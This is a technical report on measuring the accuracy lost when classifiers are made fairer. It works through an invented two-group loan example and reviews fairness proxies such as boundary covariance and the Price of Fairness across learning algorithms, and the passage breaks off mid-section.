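# Measuring the accuracy cost of fairness across different learning algorithms

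## Accuracy, unfairness and the trade-off curve

The fairness–accuracy trade-off is the loss of predictive accuracy that often follows when developers make a classifier treat groups of people more equally. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and in this report there are always two. For example, a bank's classifier accepts or rejects a loan application, and a hospital's decides whether to flag a patient for follow-up. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases with recorded outcomes, and different algorithms, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, build very different classifiers from the same records. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that counted nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer. To choose among these methods and among learning algorithms, a developer needs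 to know how much accuracy each choice loses. This requires a measure of accuracy, a measure of unfairness, and a way of reading the two together that does not depend on the inner workings of one kind of model.

### Scores, decisions and gaps

Most classifiers first compute a score for each case, often an estimate of the probability that the case is positive (for example, that a loan applicant will repay). They then accept cases that score above a threshold and reject those below it. Credit scores are a familiar example, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses them as its case study. The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups whose outcomes are compared. Deleting it from the data is not enough to make a classifier fair, because other features often reveal it.

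Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the decision (1 is positive in both cases) and G for the group, which is either A or B. Accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the share of decisions that match the outcome. An unfairness gap is the difference between the groups in some rate computed from the decisions, and most of the literature uses one of these:

- The demographic parity gap is |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)|, the difference in the share of people who receive the positive decision.
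- The equal opportunity gap is |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)|, the difference in the true positive rate. For a lender, it compares the groups only among people who would repay.
- The equalised odds gap takes that difference together with the difference in the false positive rate, which has the same formula with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1.

A figure for equalised odds means little without its formula, because papers combine the two differences in different ways. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) takes the larger one, *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) adds them, and *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) averages them.

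Anyone can compute all of these quantities from a list of decisions, outcomes and group memberships, without looking inside the model. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction. This is important for comparing algorithms because we can use the same formula to calculate the gaps for a neural network and a three-line rule of thumb.

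### Two hundred applicants

In an invented example, two groups of 100 people apply for a loan, and each applicant belongs to a tier with a known chance of being positive.

| Tier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 50 applicants, chance 0.8 | 20 applicants, chance 0.8 |
| Middle | 30 applicants, chance 0.6 | 30 applicants, chance 0.3 |
| Lower | 20 applicants, chance 0.2 | 50 applicants, chance 0.2 |

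On average, 62 people in group A and 35 in group B will turn out positive. Suppose the lender uses each person's chance of turning out positive as the score and accepts everyone above 0.5. In group A, it accepts the upper and middle tiers. It is right about 40 of the 50 people in the upper tier, 18 of the 30 in the middle tier and 16 of the 20 it rejects, or 74 in all. In group B, it accepts only the upper tier and makes 16 + 21 + 40 = 77 correct decisions. Overall, the lender makes 151 correct decisions out of 200, or 75.5%, but it accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

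To narrow the gap, the lender can reject A's middle tier as well. If that is not enough, it can then accept B's middle tier.

| Rule | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Correct, A | Correct, B | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone above 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 74 | 77 | 75.5% | 0.60 |
| Also reject A's middle tier | 50 | 20 | 68 | 77 | 72.5% | 0.30 |
| Then accept B's middle tier | 50 | 50 | 68 | 65 | 66.5% | 0 |

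The trade-off curve plots these results with the demographic parity gap on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Accuracy rises from 66.5% at a gap of zero to 72.5% at 0.30 and 75.5% at 0.60. Reducing the gap from 0.60 to 0.30 therefore lowers accuracy by three percentage points, and reducing it from 0.30 to zero lowers accuracy by another six. The second reduction lowers accuracy more because it reverses decisions that were more likely to be correct. Rejecting an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying raises the error rate from 0.4 to 0.6, so 30 such reversals lose 6 correct decisions on average. Accepting an applicant with a 0.3 chance raises it from 0.3 to 0.7, so 30 reversals lose 12. A lender who wants a point in between can accept a random half of A's middle tier, which gives, on average, 74.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.45.

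This is a trade-off curve, which shows the accuracy a method reaches at each level of unfairness as its fairness setting varies. Not every rule belongs on it. If the lender had begun at the other end, keeping A's middle tier and accepting B's, the gap would also have been 0.30, but accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 72.5%. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) defines one classifier as dominating another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and the gap and strictly better on one of them. The rule at 72.5% therefore dominates the one at 69.5%. No rule dominates any of the three in the table, which follows from the class probabilities.

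The measured unfairness depends on which gap is plotted. At a demographic parity gap of zero, the lender accepts 40 of the 62 positive applicants in A and 25 of the 35 in B, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.07, now in B's favour. For the rule that accepts everyone above 0.5, the true positive rates differ by 0.48 and the false positive rates by 0.52. Its equalised odds gap is 0.52 by Cruz and Hardt's formula, 1.00 by Chai and colleagues' formula, and 0.50 by Tang and colleagues' formula.

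A perfect predictor, one that accepted exactly the applicants who turn out positive, would accept 62% of group A and 35% of group B. Its equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.27. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity. They also object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing well in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Part of the accuracy that appears to be lost to fairness is therefore lost to a particular definition of it, and two algorithms are comparable only under the same definition.

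### Why training relies on proxies

Developers can reduce unfairness at three stages. Preprocessing alters the training data. Training-time constraints, which many papers call inprocessing, add a limit or penalty on unfairness to the optimisation that fits the model. Postprocessing leaves the trained model unchanged but adjusts its decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. The lender above used postprocessing, and its thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.25 for B turn the original scores into the rule with no demographic parity gap.

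The demographic parity gap changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce during training but is not a problem for postprocessing. Suppose an algorithm gradually adjusts its model, lowering the score of A's middle tier from 0.60 to 0.51. All 30 applicants in that tier are still above the threshold of 0.5, so the gap stays at 0.60. A slightly larger change puts them all below the threshold, and the gap drops at once to 0.30. Gradient methods, the standard way of fitting neural networks and many other models, calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter the objective and then move the weights in the direction that improves it. But a tiny change almost always leaves the gap exactly where it was, and at the jump the gradient is undefined. Accuracy has the same problem, as Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) point out in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. Training therefore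 uses smooth substitutes for both.

The usual remedy is a fairness proxy, which the training procedure controls in place of the unfairness gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, describe a common way to build one. Let t be a case's score minus the threshold. The decision is a step function of t, 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, and the method replaces it with a gentler function, such as t itself, max(t, 0), or an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With t itself, the proxy for the 200 applicants is the difference between the groups' average values of t, 0.12 − (−0.15) = 0.27. As the score of A's middle tier slides from 0.60 to 0.51, the proxy falls smoothly to 0.243. This gives the algorithm a slope to follow, although the gap itself stays at 0.60. Tree-based learners need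 a proxy too. *FairGBM* (2022), a method for gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, also replaces the step with differentiable proxies.

A proxy's shape affects how closely it tracks the gap. Khatti and colleagues prove a bound for curves that run symmetrically from 0 to 1: if every case's smoothed decision lies within γ of 0 or 1, the true demographic parity gap on the training data exceeds the limit set on the proxy by at most γ. The linear proxy has no such guarantee, and its value can be small even when the gap is large. Steeper curves approximate the step better, but Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* that steepness degrades the gradients. Khatti and colleagues, using a different solver, did not find training any harder.

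Some proxies are model-specific, meaning they use parts that only one kind of model has, such as the weights of a linear model or a case's distance to its decision boundary (the surface where the score equals the threshold). These proxies may work well for training that model, but they are much less useful for comparing different kinds of model, since a limit on the weights of a logistic regression has no counterpart in a random forest.

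### Three frontiers

A trade-off curve describes one method, while a frontier is the highest accuracy available at each level of unfairness. The frontier therefore depends on which methods are counted as available.

"Available" may mean available among models already trained. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, define the frontier this way, as the best accuracy at every level of fairness within a collection of fitted models. They always include a constant model that gives everyone the same decision, because its gap is zero. Suppose the lender's analysts have fitted just two models, one that accepts everyone above 0.5 and the dominated one that accepts everyone above 0.25. Their frontier has an accuracy of 75.5% at a demographic parity gap of 0.60 and 69.5% at 0.30. At zero only the constant model is left, which rejects all 200 applicants and is right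 for 51.5% of them. Such a frontier is easy to compute, but it depends as much on how thoroughly the analysts searched for models as on the data. *FAIR* (2020) draws one front for all trained models and another for each model family. It chooses the models on validation data and reports their results on separate test data, so that the selection does not inflate the results.

The frontier of one model type covers every model of that type, trained or not. Taufiq and colleagues write it from the other direction, as the smallest gap at a required accuracy ψ:

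τ(ψ) = minimum of gap(h) over all h in H with accuracy(h) ≥ ψ

where H is the model type, for example neural networks of a given design. Take H to be all rules that apply a single cut-off on the score to everyone. A cut-off of 0.7 reaches 72.5% at a demographic parity gap of 0.30, which the analysts had missed. But no single cut-off closes the gap except by rejecting everybody or accepting everybody, so at zero this model type still offers only 51.5%.

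The frontier of the data distribution allows any classifier. Wang and colleagues describe it as the performance limit for someone with unlimited data and computing power, and it depends on neither the model type nor the training method. For the 200 applicants, provided a classifier sees only tier and group, the frontier runs through the three points in the table, with 66.5% accuracy at zero unfairness. The single cut-off falls 15 points short of that because its model type is restricted, and nothing about the applicants forces a lender to accept the loss. The frontier does depend on whether the classifier may use the protected attribute when it decides. The rule at 66.5% accepts people from B who have a 0.3 chance of repaying and rejects people from A who have a 0.6 chance, so it needs each applicant's group. Outside invented examples, however, nobody knows the distribution. Fallah, Jordan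 and Ulichney (2025) start from this problem in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* and study how well a designer can approximate the frontier from limited data.

Papers use "model-specific" and "model-agnostic" in different ways. In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) call a frontier "model-specific" when it is obtained by altering the decisions of a single trained classifier. Chai and colleagues use the phrase for a frontier that covers every fairness intervention on one network structure, such as the image-recognition network ResNet-50, so theirs is the frontier of a model type. "Model-agnostic" has four meanings in these papers. Kim and colleagues apply it to an optimisation that assumes nothing about the model, and Chai and colleagues to the frontier of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the distribution. Padh and colleagues apply it to a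 training procedure that works with any model that gradient methods can fit, and Little and colleagues to a score that can be calculated for any collection of models. A training method can be model-agnostic in Padh and colleagues' sense even if it is guided by a proxy whose values can't be compared across models.

### When one algorithm pays less than another

Researchers plot very different models together. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares classical methods with large networks pretrained to make predictions on new tables. Two of these networks, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, had the highest average accuracy but were at the most unfair end of the frontier. The experimenters trained the paper's own model, FairTFM, with its fairness setting, λ, at 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25 to trace out a curve. A rival model, FairPFN, has no such setting, so it appears as a single point. Cruz and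 Hardt plotted 1,000 fitted models for a task of predicting income from US census data and picked out two, one more accurate and the other fairer. Neither dominated the other, so the two points alone could not show which algorithm was better.

If one algorithm's curve lies above another's at every level of the same gap, on the same population, it offers more accuracy at whatever level of fairness the user wants. Curves often cross, however, and even when they don't, comparing how much accuracy the algorithms lose can give a different ranking from comparing the accuracy they end up with. Suppose one algorithm falls from 75.5% to 72.5% accuracy when its demographic parity gap is reduced to 0.30, and another falls from 71% to 70%. The second loses two fewer percentage points, but a lender who needs a gap of 0.30 would still do better with the first, which is 2.5 points more accurate at that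 gap.

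## Covariance with the decision boundary as a stand-in for unfairness

Boundary covariance is a fairness proxy that limits how far one group's average score can rise above another's. A case's score is its signed distance to the decision boundary, positive if the classifier accepts the case and negative if it rejects it. Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed the proxy in *Fairness Constraints* (2015, published at a conference in 2017) to train fairer versions of two standard classifiers. Because the proxy is a plain average of scores, it is easy to use in training but is a poor measure for comparing algorithms.

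### An average of scores

Let zᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to group B, let z̄ be the average of z, and let dᵢ be the person's signed distance to the boundary. Over N training cases, the covariance is

Cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ

The covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary, where p is the share of cases in group A. If the two groups are the same size, it is a quarter of that difference.

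A linear classifier computes its score as θᵀx, a weighted sum of the features x with weights θ. Zafar and colleagues use this sum in place of the exact distance to the boundary, which is the sum divided by the length of the weight vector. In logistic regression the sum is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the predicted probability. For the 200 loan applicants, probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become scores of 1.39, 0.41, −0.85 and −1.39. The average score is 0.54 in group A and −0.67 in group B, so the covariance is 0.30.

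Training then minimises the classifier's usual loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c. The developer chooses c, and a smaller c is meant to give a fairer classifier. The method needs the protected attribute only during training, so the finished classifier can be attribute-blind.

### Why the constraint is easy to train with

Zafar and colleagues wanted to control the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports asks for at least 80%, and the lender who accepts 20% of group B and 80% of group A reaches 25%. This ratio changes in jumps, just as the demographic parity gap does. The covariance changes smoothly, and for a linear classifier it has a very simple form:

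Cov = θᵀv, where v = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ

The vector v depends only on the data, so the covariance is a linear function of the weights, and the permitted weights fill the space between two parallel planes. That region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. The loss of logistic regression is also convex, as is the objective of a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the empty margin on either side of its boundary. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global minimum, so standard software finds the best weights. Support vector machines with curved boundaries are also convex after a change of variables. The problem would not be convex if the covariance used true geometric distance, because that requires dividing by the length of θ.

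Therefore, no other weights of the same model type give a lower training loss at the same covariance. However, this guarantee does not extend to accuracy and the gap, the measures a user cares about.

### Results on invented and real data

*Fairness Constraints*, the longer journal version by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), gives detailed figures. In one experiment, they generated 4,000 cases with two features and made group membership either weakly or strongly correlated with the outcome. They then trained logistic regression without a bound, with a bound, and with a tighter bound.

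| Correlation | Bound on covariance | Accuracy | Acceptance rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 0.87 | 0.33 and 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Weaker | Looser | 0.82 | 0.44 and 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Weaker | Tighter | 0.74 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Stronger | None | 0.87 | 0.21 and 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Stronger | Looser | 0.71 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Stronger | Tighter | 0.60 | 0.47 and 0.46 | 0.01 |

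Here the proxy worked as intended, and closing the gap in acceptance rates lowered accuracy by 13 points in one case and 27 in the other. Covariance tracked unfairness less closely for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. On strongly correlated data, the two groups' acceptance rates were still 0.45 and 0.37 when the covariance bound was set to zero.

The real data came from two public datasets. Adult holds census records of 45,222 people in the US, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Bank holds records of 41,188 clients, used to predict who will take out a term deposit. Ordinary logistic regression was right 84.6% of the time on Adult and accepted 8% of women and 26% of men. On Bank it was right 91.1% of the time and accepted 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of other clients. Lowering c narrowed the gap on both datasets, by about as much on the test data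 as on the training data.

Separate thresholds for each group gave the best results of all the methods tested, but they need the protected attribute at decision time. When the constrained logistic regression could also use the attribute, training it with the proxy worked almost as well as thresholds on Adult and Bank. On Adult, it reached 83.9% accuracy with a gap of 0.09, compared with 84.0% and a gap of 0.07 for thresholds. On Bank, it reached 90.8% with a gap of 0.01, compared with 90.9% and no gap for thresholds.

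Zafar and colleagues also adapted the covariance to error rates by counting only misclassified cases. This version is no longer convex, so they solved it with a heuristic. They tested it by predicting reoffending among 5,287 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset. Ordinary logistic regression was 66.4% accurate, with false positive rates of 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The constraint reduced that difference from 18 percentage points to 3, with an accuracy of 65.3%. Group thresholds did slightly better, with a difference of 1 point and an accuracy of 66.1%.

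Even so, the link between c and the acceptance rates is only an observed pattern. Zafar and colleagues write that it depends on the classifier and the dataset, and that they could not derive it. They expect the covariance to be roughly zero when two groups have equal acceptance rates, but a covariance of zero does not guarantee equal acceptance rates.

### The same decisions can have any covariance

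Multiplying every score of the lender's logistic regression by ten raises the covariance from 0.30 to 3.0, but nobody crosses the boundary, so accuracy and the gap stay the same. Dividing every weight by four lowers the covariance to 0.08, which satisfies a bound of 0.1, but the lender still accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Training will not normally shrink the weights this far, because that raises the logistic loss, but it can achieve part of the required reduction in covariance this way. Regularisation, which keeps weights small to prevent overfitting, also lowers the covariance. Only a bound of exactly zero is unaffected by scale.

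Different models also score in different units. Logistic regression uses log-odds, while a support vector machine sets its scale by requiring correctly classified cases to score at least 1 on their side of the boundary. A covariance of 0.1 in one is therefore not comparable to a covariance of 0.1 in the other. The covariance also depends on group sizes through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.219 for women and men in Adult but 0.046 for the two age groups in Bank, because 95% of the clients are between 25 and 60. The same difference in average scores thus gives a covariance almost five times as large on Adult as on Bank.

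### Zero covariance with a large gap

Suppose ten people in group A and ten in group B have these scores:

| Group | Eight people | Two people | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| B | −1 | +4 | 0 | 20% |

The covariance is zero even though the demographic parity gap is 0.60, because in each group the two people far from the boundary cancel out the eight who are close to it. Adding 2 to everybody's score leaves group A at 80% accepted but raises group B to 100%, so the gap becomes 0.20 in the other direction. Adding 5 instead makes the classifier accept everyone, which closes the gap. The covariance stays at zero each time because adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the difference between the groups' average scores.

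This can happen without such an artificial arrangement. If the lender fits a logistic regression with a separate weight for each tier in each group, and requires zero covariance, the model predicts probabilities of 0.69, 0.49 and 0.09 for the three tiers of group A, and 0.91, 0.41 and 0.31 for those of group B. The groups' average log-odds are equal, but only the top tier in each group is above 0.5. The lender therefore accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 0.30 under the strictest bound the method allows.

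### Models without a comparable distance

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in the same leaf the same score. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common outcome among the most similar past cases. Neither has a weight vector or produces the signed distance that the formula uses. Zafar and colleagues limit their claims for the method to convex margin-based classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines.

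A developer can replace the distance in the formula with another score, but the result is then a different quantity. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the largest class probability from neural networks that learn new image classes from a few examples. For the same decisions on the 200 applicants, the covariance is 0.30 with the log-odds, 0.07 with the plain probabilities and −0.01 with the largest class probability, which averages 0.74 in group A and 0.77 in group B. The sign changes because the largest class probability measures confidence, so a confident rejection counts as much as a confident acceptance.

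*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) adds to logistic regression a penalty on mutual information, the number of bits that a decision reveals about a person's group. The penalty is calculated from predicted probabilities so that the training objective stays smooth. For the lender, the mutual information is 0.05 bits when calculated from probabilities and 0.28 bits when calculated from the actual decisions. In experiments by Zafar and colleagues, this penalty did slightly worse than the covariance constraint on the Adult dataset and slightly better on Bank.

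For decision trees, *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2010) changed the rule that picks each question. The ordinary rule picks the question that gives the most information about the outcome. One version of the new rule subtracts the information the question gives about the protected attribute. Separating the lender's upper tier from everyone else gives 0.16 bits about repayment and 0.07 about the group, so the question scores 0.09. The rule acts on one question at a time, and none of its settings corresponds to a covariance bound of 0.1 or to a given weight on Kamishima's penalty.

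### How far the proxy and the gap drift apart

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, measured the drift on six real datasets. Their classifiers scored each case by its similarity to up to 1,000 training cases. They used two measures of similarity, the linear kernel, which gives a straight boundary, and the rbf kernel, which gives a flexible curved one. They trained each classifier without a constraint, with the covariance held to zero, and with their own method, SearchFair. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data for Adult and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to predict whether the person is smiling. The protected attribute in both is sex.

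| Data and kernel | Training | Difference in average scores | Demographic parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, linear | Zero covariance | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, linear | SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Adult, linear | No constraint | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Adult, linear | Zero covariance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Adult, linear | SearchFair | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
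| Adult, rbf | No constraint | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Adult, rbf | Zero covariance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Adult, rbf | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

On CelebA, the covariance constraint almost eliminated the difference in average scores but barely changed the fairness gap. SearchFair almost closed that gap while leaving most of the difference in scores. Ranking the two classifiers by covariance would therefore favor the less fair one.

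The flexible classifier on Adult did worse than the linear one under the same constraint. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can meet the bound by moving the scores of a few selected cases a long way, like the people at −4 and +4 above. In a separate test with 1,000 training cases from Adult, they found that tightening the bound changed the gap only when strong regularisation kept the model simple.

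Part of this failure came from tuning. The main experiments chose settings such as regularisation strength for accuracy alone. When the researchers instead chose the most accurate settings among those with a gap below 0.05, the covariance constraint did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets, although it still failed on CelebA with the linear kernel. They object that this leaves unclear whether the constraint or the tuning made the classifier fair. That matters for judging the constraint, but a practitioner who only wants a fair classifier can use both.

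SearchFair itself trains with a proxy. It adds a smooth unfairness term to the loss, with a weight λ, and measures the real gap after training. A small λ usually favours one group and a large λ favours the other. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap varies continuously with λ, so some value between the two closes it. The method halves the interval ten times to find that value. On Adult the resulting classifier was fair, but its error was 0.24, the same as that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

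### Proxies with a ceiling

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) attributes the drift to cases far from the boundary. A decision counts as 0 or 1 however far the case is from the boundary, but the case's contribution to the covariance has no upper limit. The remedy is to apply a curve that levels off to the score, t. This table shows the difference between the groups' averages after applying several curves to the twenty people with scores of ±1 and ±4. The last two columns repeat the calculation with all scores multiplied or divided by ten.

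| Curve in place of the decision | Original scores | Times ten | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual gap) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| t, as in the covariance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(0, t) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| tanh(3 · max(0, t)) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The curves that level off approximate the gap more closely, so they work better for training. They still depend on the scale of the scores, which makes them unreliable for comparing models.

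Bounding the curve also makes training more stable. If the curve stays between 0 and 1, the difference between the groups stays between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. The covariance has no such limit. Yao and colleagues designed a more general sigmoid, with proven bounds on unfairness and variance, and a training procedure that repeatedly reduces the distance between the proxy and the gap. On three real datasets, their methods gave fairer and more stable results than existing proxies, at similar accuracy.

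The tanh curve in the last row comes from Padh and colleagues, who prove that tanh(c · max(0, t)) approaches the yes-or-no decision as c grows. They chose c = 3 by experiment and trained a small neural network with two hidden layers, looking at each step for a change in the weights that would improve both prediction and fairness. The fairness objective includes a small share of the prediction loss, because otherwise the network could satisfy it by giving everyone the same answer.

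| Dataset | Gap, no constraint | Gap, tanh | Error, no constraint | Error, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Dutch census | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The network lost at most one point of accuracy and at least halved the gap each time. This is good evidence that the tanh curve works in training, but much weaker evidence that it is better than covariance, because Padh and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from Lohaus and colleagues, whose classifiers used kernels. Any difference could come from the curve, the network or the way of choosing the final model. The gap of 0.20 and error of 0.18 that Padh and colleagues list for the covariance constraint on Adult are for the rbf kernel. The linear version and SearchFair both had no gap and an error of 0.24 on the same data.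 Neither SearchFair's result nor the network's dominates the other.

### When a surrogate gives the right classifier

Despite these failures, there is a good case for proxies, because optimising accuracy and the gap directly soon becomes too slow on large datasets. A developer needs to know whether minimising the smooth substitute, or surrogate, leads to the right decisions. Statisticians call a surrogate Fisher consistent if minimising it leads to the right decisions given unlimited data and no restriction on the model.

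*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) considers an objective equal to the classification error minus λ times a second error, the error from treating each decision as a guess at the person's group. A larger λ therefore favors decisions that reveal less about the group. Practical methods replace both errors with smooth losses. The paper proves exactly when minimizing the smooth version gives the same decisions as minimizing the true objective. The condition depends only on the slopes of the two losses at a score of zero, and the losses must satisfy it as a pair because they interact.

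They also prove a calibration inequality. Call the distance between an objective's current value and its lowest possible value its excess. The inequality has the form

ψ(excess of the true objective) ≤ excess of the surrogate objective

where ψ is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. If the pair is Fisher consistent, ψ is also invertible, so driving the surrogate to its minimum drives the true objective to its minimum as well. Song and colleagues work out ψ for the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. Their results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, for both attribute-aware and attribute-blind classifiers.

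If the lender retrains the flexible logistic regression, adding λ times the covariance to the average loss instead of bounding the covariance, the total is lowest when each tier's predicted probability equals the true chance minus λ/2 in group A, or plus λ/2 in group B. The lender therefore accepts people from A whose chance is above 0.5 + λ/2 and people from B whose chance is above 0.5 − λ/2. This matches the optimal rule that Song and colleagues state for an attribute-aware classifier under demographic parity. With λ = 0.3, the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.35, and the lender gets 72.5% accuracy at a gap of 0.30, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach at that gap.

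The covariance of this classifier is −0.14. If covariance measured unfairness, the minus sign would mean that the classifier favours group B, but it accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The sign points to the wrong group even though the penalty led training to an optimal rule.

The penalty cannot be raised far enough to close the gap completely. Closing it means accepting B's middle tier, which requires λ above 0.4. But at 0.4 the predicted probability for A's lower tier would have to be 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so its score falls without bound and the objective has no minimum. Song and colleagues' simulations examine this kind of problem, in which the choice of λ determines whether the surrogate can be minimised properly. Their guarantee also assumes a model that can take any shape, and a straight boundary may be unable to represent the optimal rule.

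### A training setting or a reported result

Researchers can use a covariance bound to produce a range of classifiers, as long as they compare them using accuracy and the gap on test data. Zafar and colleagues varied the bound c to trace a curve for their own method, and plotted it alongside group thresholds and Kamishima's penalty on axes that apply to all three methods. The same practice works for a penalty on regression weights or a splitting rule in a tree.

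Using the bound as the level of fairness can reverse the comparison between algorithms. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers with linear and rbf kernels on Adult under a bound of zero. The linear classifier's error rose from 0.19 to 0.24, while the rbf classifier's stayed at 0.18. A developer who regarded the two as equally fair would conclude that fairness reduces the linear classifier's accuracy by five points and doesn't reduce the rbf classifier's. But the linear classifier had closed a gap of 0.25, while the rbf classifier had only narrowed its gap from 0.21 to 0.20.

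## The Price of Fairness in linear and logistic regression

The Price of Fairness is the factor by which a model's loss grows when its unfairness must fall to a chosen fraction of its unconstrained level. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the length of a prison sentence, and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A less accurate model can appear to lose less, because the price is calculated relative to each model's own unconstrained loss and unfairness. This complicates comparisons between different models, although the price may seem better suited to them than boundary covariance because it has no units.

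### Penalties on pairs of people

Both models score a person by a weighted sum of features, written here as w·x. To measure unfairness, Berk and colleagues pair each person in group A with each person in group B and compare their scores. Pairs with similar outcomes count for more, because the aim is to treat people alike if they turned out alike. There are two main penalties:

Individual penalty = (1/(n₁n₂)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)²

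Group penalty = [(1/(n₁n₂)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)]²

Here i is a person in group A, j is a person in group B, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The weight d depends on their outcomes, yᵢ and yⱼ. For yes-or-no outcomes, d is 1 if both had the same outcome and 0 otherwise. For numerical outcomes, d is e^(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²), which shrinks as the difference between the outcomes grows.

The individual penalty squares the score differences between the groups before averaging them, while the group penalty squares their average. Suppose four people all repaid their loans, two in group A and two in group B, and each group has one score of +1 and one of −1. The four differences between a score in A and a score in B are 0, 2, −2 and 0. These cancel out, so the group penalty is zero, but the individual penalty is 2 even though the classifier accepts half of each group. A third, hybrid penalty for yes-or-no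 outcomes lets differences cancel only among people with the same outcome. It averages the differences separately for positive pairs and negative pairs, squares both averages and adds them.

Training minimises

loss(w) + λ · penalty(w) + γ‖w‖

where the loss is the mean squared error for linear regression and the usual logistic loss for logistic regression. The last term is regularisation, with strength γ. All the parts are convex, so standard software can find the minimum. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the model approaches a constant prediction, which has no penalty because everyone gets the same score. Varying λ between these extremes traces a trade-off curve.

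These penalties are proxies for fairness because they depend on scores rather than decisions. If d is the same for every pair, the group penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average scores, so it is closely related to boundary covariance. Its size is just as hard to interpret, because both measures change with the scale of the scores. In the two-group example, assuming each tier has its expected number of repayments, the lender's logistic regression has a group penalty of 0.19, an individual penalty of 1.32 and a hybrid penalty of 1.72.

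### From a penalty to a price

Berk and colleagues first plotted error against the penalty for each dataset. The shapes of the curves were informative, but the penalty's scale varied so much between datasets that the numbers were hard to compare. They therefore rescaled each curve by its unconstrained end:

PoF(α) = (lowest loss(w) with penalty(w) ≤ α · penalty(w*)) / loss(w*)

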